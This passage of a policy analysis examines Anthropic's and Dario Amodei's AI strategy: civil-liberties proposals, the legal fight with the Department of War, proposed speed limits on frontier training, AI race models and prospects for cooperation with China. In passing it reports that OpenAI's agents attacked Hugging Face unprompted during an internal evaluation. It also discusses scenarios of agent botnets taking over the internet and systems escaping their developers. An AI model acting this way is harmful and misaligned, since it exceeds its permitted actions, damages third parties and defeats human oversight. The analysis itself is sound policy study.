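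Investors are another audience. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, after announcing that it was moving towards a share listing, and a technology that can do most human work would justify a very high share price. But frightening the public can also hurt a company that needs permits and customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, found Amodei "changing the narrative" in May 2026, at about the time of an Anthropic briefing for the financial industry. Amodei had begun to stress that automating 90 percent of a job could make workers ten times as productive. A month later, in an essay about policy, he again warned that lasting job losses might be an "intrinsic property of the technology". If Anthropic were choosing its message to increase sales, the milder version would probably dominate, since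 few employers want their staff to fear software they have just bought.

In that June essay, Amodei denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. Anthropic's head of economics has so far found little sign of the damage to jobs that Amodei predicts, and the company let him say so publicly. Anthropic could do more to answer the charge by reporting how many of its large customers cut or expanded their staff after adopting Claude, which is close to what it wants governments to require of every AI company.

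## What if the leading democracy itself misuses AI?

Amodei warns that a ruler with AI would no longer need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. His warning has mostly concerned autocracies such as China, but Anthropic's strategy would give the American government the same tools, so the strategy depends on that government's restraint.

### How Amodei describes the danger

In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI creates a "perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". An automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders quickly or in secret, before judges or legislators had time to respond.

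A government could carry out mass surveillance using data that already exists. American agencies generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history, but they can buy similar data from commercial brokers. Until now, the work of reading it all has limited its use. If an analyst needed ten minutes to go through one person's records, covering 270 million American adults would take 45 million hours, or a year's work for about 22,500 analysts. If a model could do it for 10 cents a person, the whole job would cost $27 million. Amodei thinks such a system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life, which civil liberties law never anticipated.

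He also worries that AI could give a modern company many of the powers of a state, as the East India Company once had. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

### Four proposals

Amodei first proposes that fully autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that direct them, be accountable to courts, legislation and senior officers. Judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. A judge could use the switch only if someone alerted her in time, and an enemy who got hold of it could disable an army. The weakness of training is that in a coup, two people may both claim to be the lawful commander, and the weapons would have to choose between them.

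He would also ban these weapons inside the United States, for police as well as soldiers, while allowing them against foreign enemies such as an invading Russian army. This is probably the easiest proposal to write into law, and a violation would be hard to hide. But a president willing to send armed drones into American cities might ignore the ban too, so it needs the off switch as a backup.

The third proposal would stop agencies from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. Purchases leave contracts and invoices, which makes a ban fairly easy to enforce. The ban would not cover tax records and other data the government already holds, or what people post publicly.

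Finally, anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory penalty or a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in their case. Amodei compares this to the right to a lawyer. The right would create customers for Anthropic, and it could conflict with limits on the most dangerous models, because a defendant could demand a restricted model if prosecutors had used one.

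Amodei called these "policy ideas we should consider". Anthropic published detailed proposals on testing and jobs alongside the essay, but nothing comparable on civil liberties.

### The dispute with the Department of War

By then, Anthropic was already in court over two of these issues against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the best public account of how the dispute began. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested.

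American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. The terms allowed agencies to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, Anthropic also permitted weapons development.

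Anthropic always prohibited two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once a model was running on military systems, the company could not read users' questions, change the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Because agencies can legally buy Americans' data in bulk, accepting "all lawful uses" would have required Anthropic to permit a practice that Amodei wants Congress to ban.

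Relations worsened further when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

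On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had suggested using the same Act to make utilities connect new power plants.

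Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

The department made its formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here", but they never signed one. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

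### Two laws, two courts

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin first ruled for the company on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

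| | Title 10, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | The department can exclude Claude from its own and its contractors' work for it |

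Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude. The government's lawyers later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

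In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas based the majority's decision on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's "noble intentions." He and Judge Neomi Rao found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they also treated the department's failure to follow the Act's notice procedures as harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act requires malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

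The majority's reasoning could apply to any leading AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also affects Amodei's first proposal. If a company trained a weapon to refuse unlawful orders, officials could call that manipulation too. Congress could prevent this by making such training compulsory.

The 2018 designation remains in force. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Civilian agencies may still use Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree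 to a rehearing. The article noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should have the last word?

The government's case is stronger than Trump's and Hegseth's posts suggested. Unlike Amodei, elected officials answer to voters. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Katsas worried about a model shutting down during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for the company's approval.

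These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. They don't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated commercial work. The government also undermined its claim that Anthropic was dangerous by continuing to discuss using Mythos with the company. The National Security Agency began deploying the model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

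In October, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the ruling would let this and later administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor". A company that expects such punishment has a reason to agree to whatever the department wants.

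OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as strict as Anthropic's, they alone cannot explain why the Pentagon hired one company and blacklisted the other. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business.

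### The order on Fable and Mythos

The Pentagon had demanded to use Claude more broadly. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access, which led the company to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

The government had a plausible reason for the order, because models that can break into infrastructure are dangerous in the wrong hands. But Anthropic had already banned users in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the order must have mainly affected customers in other countries, including American allies. Only days earlier, Amodei had proposed that democracies share AI's benefits.

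Fable 5's later return to the market does little to reassure allies. A Dutch hospital or a Japanese bank that relies on Claude now knows that an American department can cut off its access overnight, without publishing a finding. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, and many of the best are Chinese. Orders like this one could therefore push customers towards the Chinese suppliers that Anthropic wants democracies to outcompete.

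Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months but obeyed the Commerce Department within a day. A company can refuse to sign a contract much more easily than it can refuse a government order.

### One government and its contractors

Critics can object that the "democracies" in Amodei's argument are in practice the American government and a few companies it can reward, punish or command. No coalition yet exists in which allies have a vote. A lead in AI would also belong to whoever held office when powerful AI arrived. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would arrive under the present administration, so the first government to have it could be the one that blacklisted the company.

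Elections limit this danger, but Amodei fears that a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Falling behind China would not solve the problem, since a government without a lead could still use drones and surveillance against its own citizens. But rivalry with China gives officials a standing argument against restraint. The D.C. Circuit's caution in April shows how readily judges defer when the government cites national security.

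Anthropic argues that democracies should build safeguards while they build their lead. Amodei would require every member of his coalition, including the United States, to adopt protections like his four proposals. He also wants checks on AI companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example.

Legislators have so far focused far more on the lead than on protecting civil liberties. Congress is close to passing three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, while Amodei's June essay named no bill for any of his civil liberties proposals. The dispute with the Pentagon also suggests that courts may be too slow to stop misuse. Lin gave Anthropic its first ruling 17 days after it sued and a final one after about five and a half months. That is quick for a lawsuit, but a government using AI to seize power might need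 only days.

Anthropic's refusal did not settle how the military may use AI either, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. Only a law would bind them all. Such a law may have support beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI says it backs legislation on the riskiest military uses. Next year's defence bill could include a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and limits on buying Americans' data, just as this year's is expected to include the chip controls.

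## Can US companies slow down and still stay ahead of China?

Courts and legislators need time to build the safeguards Amodei wants, and since September 2026 he has asked AI companies to slow down to give them some of that time. In January he still thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. He now believes that democracies can slow down, but by no more than the length of their lead.

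### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

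Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. When campaigners called for a pause that year, models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so safety researchers had little to study. Researchers can now learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

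He proposed three steps, none of which would halt training altogether:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as METR's staff, would have permanent access to a company much like an employee's. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements would need government support because they are legally difficult.
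- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. That summer, Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the letter.

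### Five rules for Congress

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The table is based on the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model when they begin training it and when their own staff begin using it, as well as before general release. They publish serious incidents. |
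| Testing and audits | A government agency or an approved outsider tests the models. Officials can stop the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a set procedure. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators have access close to an employee's. |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait. |
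| Standards matched to ability | Officials can stop the training or deployment of a model that lacks the safety and security its abilities call for. |

The most important change from Anthropic's June testing framework is the attention to models that only their developer can use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only from a model's release would have come too late.

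The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helps design another.

### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It says no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if the work is unfinished in January.

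Anthropic also began a trial in which a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it may help with research on future models, except for safety work. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News, and it now confines its most sensitive training to tightly restricted computers. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse.

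These losses are real but modest. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so it already had new products to sell when it paused. METR had estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks of a year would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic lost less than that because smaller research projects continued.

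### Paying for safety with months

As he did in 2025, Amodei reconciles a slowdown with a lead by treating the lead as time that companies can spend on safety. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and export controls and measures against distillation add months to it. "The Free World Must Prevail", in *Situational Awareness*, made the same connection between a lead and safety earlier.

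The cost of the speed limit depends on how much a new model would help. Suppose it makes research *r* times as fast as the old model does, and the company must wait *W* months before using it. The company keeps working with the old model during the wait, so the time it loses is

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

With a 90-day wait and a new model that makes research 25 percent faster, a company loses 3 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 0.6 months. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 1.5 months. If the model could do nearly all the research, the company would lose almost the full three months. The rule therefore sets companies back most when AI is accelerating fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

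The other rules are harder to price. Suppose risk assessments cost half a month per model and the evaluators cost nothing. Tests before release delay sales, but they need not delay research. A company that meets the safety standards loses no further time, while one that fails them could lose any amount. The total is then about one month per model at today's modest acceleration, or two months if each model doubles the speed. With two new models a year, the lead shrinks as follows, assuming that China neither speeds up nor slows down:

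| Lead at the start | After one year, modest acceleration | After one year, fast acceleration | After two years, fast acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | Lost |
| 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |

The six- and 12-month figures are the ends of Amodei's range for the usual American lead. The nine-month figure is the sum of the seven months that Epoch AI measures and the two months that ChinaTalk adds for models American companies have not yet released.

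Cutting China's compute could offset the time US companies lose to safety rules. The IFP estimates discussed earlier imply that the effective compute behind the best models grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, halving China's compute would put it about three months further behind. By the same arithmetic, that would offset the delay from roughly a year and a half of Amodei's rules under modest acceleration, or about nine months of them under fast acceleration.

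China would probably slow down somewhat too, because its developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk calls following closely behind "drafting" and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. If American companies held back each release for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It also points out that a slowdown could lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. That supports Anthropic's decision to spend part of its six weeks on security.

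Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain a year at most on its own. Its researchers give an example with invented figures, in which racing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover and careful pacing within the American lead reduces that risk to about 40 percent. A slowdown long enough to bring such a risk close to zero would need China's cooperation.

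### When does a bigger lead make the leader careful?

A company with extra time may not use it for safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this question with a mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013.

In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

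Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. The follower would then win safely with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely choose

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

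If full precautions take 12 months and losing to China is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a seven-month lead allows a safety level of 7/12, or 58 percent. A 12-month lead allows 100 percent, and any lead beyond that adds nothing to safety. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5), a six-month lead would be enough for full precautions. Amodei believes a Chinese victory could make repression permanent, so he would need a longer lead before taking full precautions than if he thought losing less harmful.

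The nearest competitor may not be Chinese. Suppose another American company is two months behind and *e* is 0.5, because losing to it would be bad but bearable. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 33 percent, however far behind China is, and export controls would not change that. A law that slows all American companies equally would prevent the domestic competitor from overtaking the leader. A longer lead over China would make the leader safer only with such a law in place. The rules Amodei proposes and his chip policy therefore depend on each other more than supporters of either usually admit.

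Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is just behind has a reason to cut corners. For that reason, embedded evaluators should be careful about publishing exact measures of capability. But their model doesn't include promises that an evaluator could verify, so it leaves out the main benefit of having evaluators.

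It also assumes that every team knows the danger and wants to avoid it. A leader may think the risk is small, or may earn so much from each new model that it keeps developing at full speed even when no competitor is close. In that case, a longer lead only lets it release the same risky system with less competition.

### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

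The change follows the logic of the race model. If a company pauses alone while a less careful competitor is just behind, the competitor takes the lead and the world is no safer. But Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that evidence, Anthropic would seldom have the lead its policy requires, so its promise to pause would seldom apply.

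The November delay supports Anthropic's case because the company slowed down without such a lead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. But six weeks is about as much as a company could give up without falling far behind, and the original start date was an internal plan. The embedded evaluators could make the claim more convincing by confirming that Anthropic moved the date and how it used the time.

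### Would pacing create a cartel?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected within hours of the second essay's publication. He argued that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei proposed no safeguard against abuse of power by the officials who could switch off a model.

The worry about a cartel has an economic basis. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each could save billions on training while customers kept paying for existing models and missed out on the better, cheaper ones that competition would have produced. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, which is presumably why Amodei thinks some coordination needs government support.

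Amodei's proposal for Congress is less suspicious than an agreement between companies would be. The speed limit would restrain whichever companies are advancing the frontier, so smaller companies could catch up. He would also let states pass stricter rules in many areas and keep companies liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they followed the AI rules. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

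Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, especially after the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5. A fixed wait is hard to abuse because it applies to everyone, but a power to stop training involves judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei's version includes a set procedure but lets the agency extend the wait at its discretion. Congress could limit each extension to 30 days and require the agency to publish its reason.

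### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

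If Sacks's figure is right, Amodei's rules would use up between a fifth and two thirds of the lead in their first year. That is a serious loss, and it would end the lead if China also found a way round the chip controls. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the lead because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its Chinese rival's speed with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

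Parrack also argues that rushing causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents misbehaved. His argument depends on the chip controls remaining effective, and a stolen model could immediately wipe out the benefit of better research.

Washington has not acted as though every month counted either. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei both want to keep China behind, but that Trump was open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips and avoided tougher action on smuggling, partly because he feared Beijing would restrict rare earths.

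The administration's main concession to the safety side is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and none of the reported provisions limits how fast companies can train new models.

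Amodei's five rules now depend on a Congress that Democrats will control from January. Stanton expects Democrats to try to pass a law but expects the White House to respond coolly. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic have also responded coolly to the proposals.

### How far ahead is far enough?

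In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people told her on a visit to Washington that the United States should get further ahead first and slow down afterwards. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any speed limit.

Qian thinks this comes more from anxiety than from evidence. When people see that Chinese models are behind, they point to some other Chinese strength, such as electricity, data or talent. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it can't use the surplus for AI. On talent, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

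Amodei's wording makes this problem worse. A government that must keep the lead as large as possible has a reason never to use any of it for safety, since each month used that way shortens the lead by a month. Anthropic's policy doesn't solve the problem either, because the company can interpret a "significant" lead however it needs to.

Congress could decide in advance how large a lead the US needs for the speed limit to apply. For example, the limit could apply in full while independent tests put China at least six months behind, shrink to a 30-day delay when the gap falls to four months, and end when it falls to two. Evaluators would have to use unpublished tests and count models that American companies have not released. Otherwise, companies could hide part of their lead to escape the rule. The thresholds would be arbitrary, but legislators would have to explain the purpose of a lead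 before asking for a longer one.

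## Does seeking a lead over China help or hinder cooperation with it?

A slowdown in AI development that lasts longer than the American lead would need China's agreement. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to agree when the United States is far ahead, while critics reply that trying to get far ahead gives China a reason to refuse.

### What Anthropic has said about working with China

In 2017, Amodei warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American chip policy. By February 2025 he took the race for granted, telling ChinaTalk that the two countries would by default build the technology as fast as they could. Congress can bind all American companies with one law, but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments.

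He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation but thought governments should try. He guessed that treaties or shared goals might make the world 10 percent safer, which would be worth having. As he understood it, American officials who had gone to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. He thought only a convincing demonstration that AI threatened human civilisation could change much, and he told campaigners for a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task".

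The same month, after the Paris AI summit, Anthropic asked that the next summit make the need for democracies "to keep the lead" a central feature. China takes part in these summits, so the company was proposing that the summit discuss how to stay ahead of one of its participants.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that a lead over China would help cooperation with it. The company supported talks with Chinese safety experts and wrote that they are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". It also argued that a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

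Amodei's September essay made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps. He imagined four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a critical opinion column. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. Just below the pause is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on the Cold War's SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. He called a pause agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

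On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. China has a permanent seat on the Council but would not be part of the coalition Amodei proposed in June.

In November, Amodei restated the global step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also argued that halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

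By then, the attack on Hugging Face had given Amodei much of the evidence he lacked in 2025, but it hadn't persuaded either government. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and Beijing rejected a coordinated slowdown.

### The lead as a bargaining position

Anthropic has not explained in detail why a lead would make Beijing more cooperative. The natural explanation is that a country accepts a deal when its alternatives are worse, and falling far behind in AI would worsen China's.

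Suppose Beijing values an agreement at *D* if Washington keeps its side, expects that with probability *p*, and values carrying on without an agreement at *W*. If a broken promise is worth nothing to it, Beijing signs only when

*p* × *D* > *W*

If *D* is 80 and the American lead is short, *W* might be 50 and *p* 0.8, so the deal is worth 64 and Beijing signs. With a long lead, *W* might fall to 30. But a dominant country can break its promises more safely, so *p* would probably fall too. If it falls to 0.5, the deal is worth 40 and Beijing still signs. If it falls to 0.3, the deal is worth 24 and Beijing refuses. These numbers are invented, but they show that a larger lead can make a deal more or less likely, depending on whether it worsens China's alternatives more than it weakens China's trust.

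The argument also depends on offering Beijing something it wants. Chips are the obvious choice, but Anthropic wants to withhold them. It also bans Chinese-owned companies from using its models. In 2024 Amodei proposed sharing AI's benefits, such as medicines, with countries that joined the democracies' strategy, but the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to support a plan to promote democracy in return.

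Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who write on AI and law, have changed their emphasis on this question. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for Washington. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

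A threat works as leverage only if the other side can avoid it by complying. If Washington keeps chip controls whatever Beijing does, they may slow China down, but they give it no reason to sign an agreement. Amodei's promise to keep the controls undercuts the bargaining argument, unless he would accept relaxing some of them in return for a good agreement. He doesn't offer that in the passages where he sets out the global step.

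Trust between the United States and China is low for reasons unrelated to AI, and American chip policy lowers it further. After Washington's reversals on Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that one president's concession would last under the next president, or even for another three months.

China might also prefer to wait. ChinaTalk describes it as "drafting" behind American companies, and a country only six months behind has little reason to accept a permanent limit. But if China depends on following those companies, it has less to gain from waiting if they slow down. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies, which makes the bargaining problem less urgent but doesn't solve it.

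Anthropic's own timeline also makes waiting risky. If Washington puts off serious bargaining with China until it has the long lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028, the most dangerous systems may exist before the talks make progress.

### Does the race have a winner?

Max Tegmark called the entente strategy a delusion in an essay published soon after Amodei proposed it. Tegmark thinks the race to build AI that outperforms people at everything is a "suicide race", because developers are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it. If nobody can control it, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company finishes first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser.

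He wants governments to allow AI systems that people can control and that serve particular purposes, such as discovering drugs, and to set safety standards that uncontrollable systems would fail. Each government could adopt the standards out of self-interest, since neither would want its own companies to build something it could not control. Both would then want other countries to follow. On this view, cooperation can begin with each country's own rules, without either side first winning a lead.

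Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he questions whether the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength.

Amodei replies that the risk isn't fixed. He compares his critics' view to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", and believes that careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back can make the danger very small. So the disagreement is mostly about how hard powerful AI is to control. A lead helps if careful developers can control such AI, because it gives them time to be careful. Otherwise, the lead only determines whose mistake comes first. Today's evidence doesn't settle whether they can. Developers have made models more useful and obedient in everyday work, but OpenAI did not foresee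 its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which concerns a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue that the assumptions that would justify racing also make racing dangerous:

- If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack first, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect.
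- A system strong enough to defeat a great power may also be strong enough to escape its developers.
- Whoever controls such a system could use it against citizens at home, so the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

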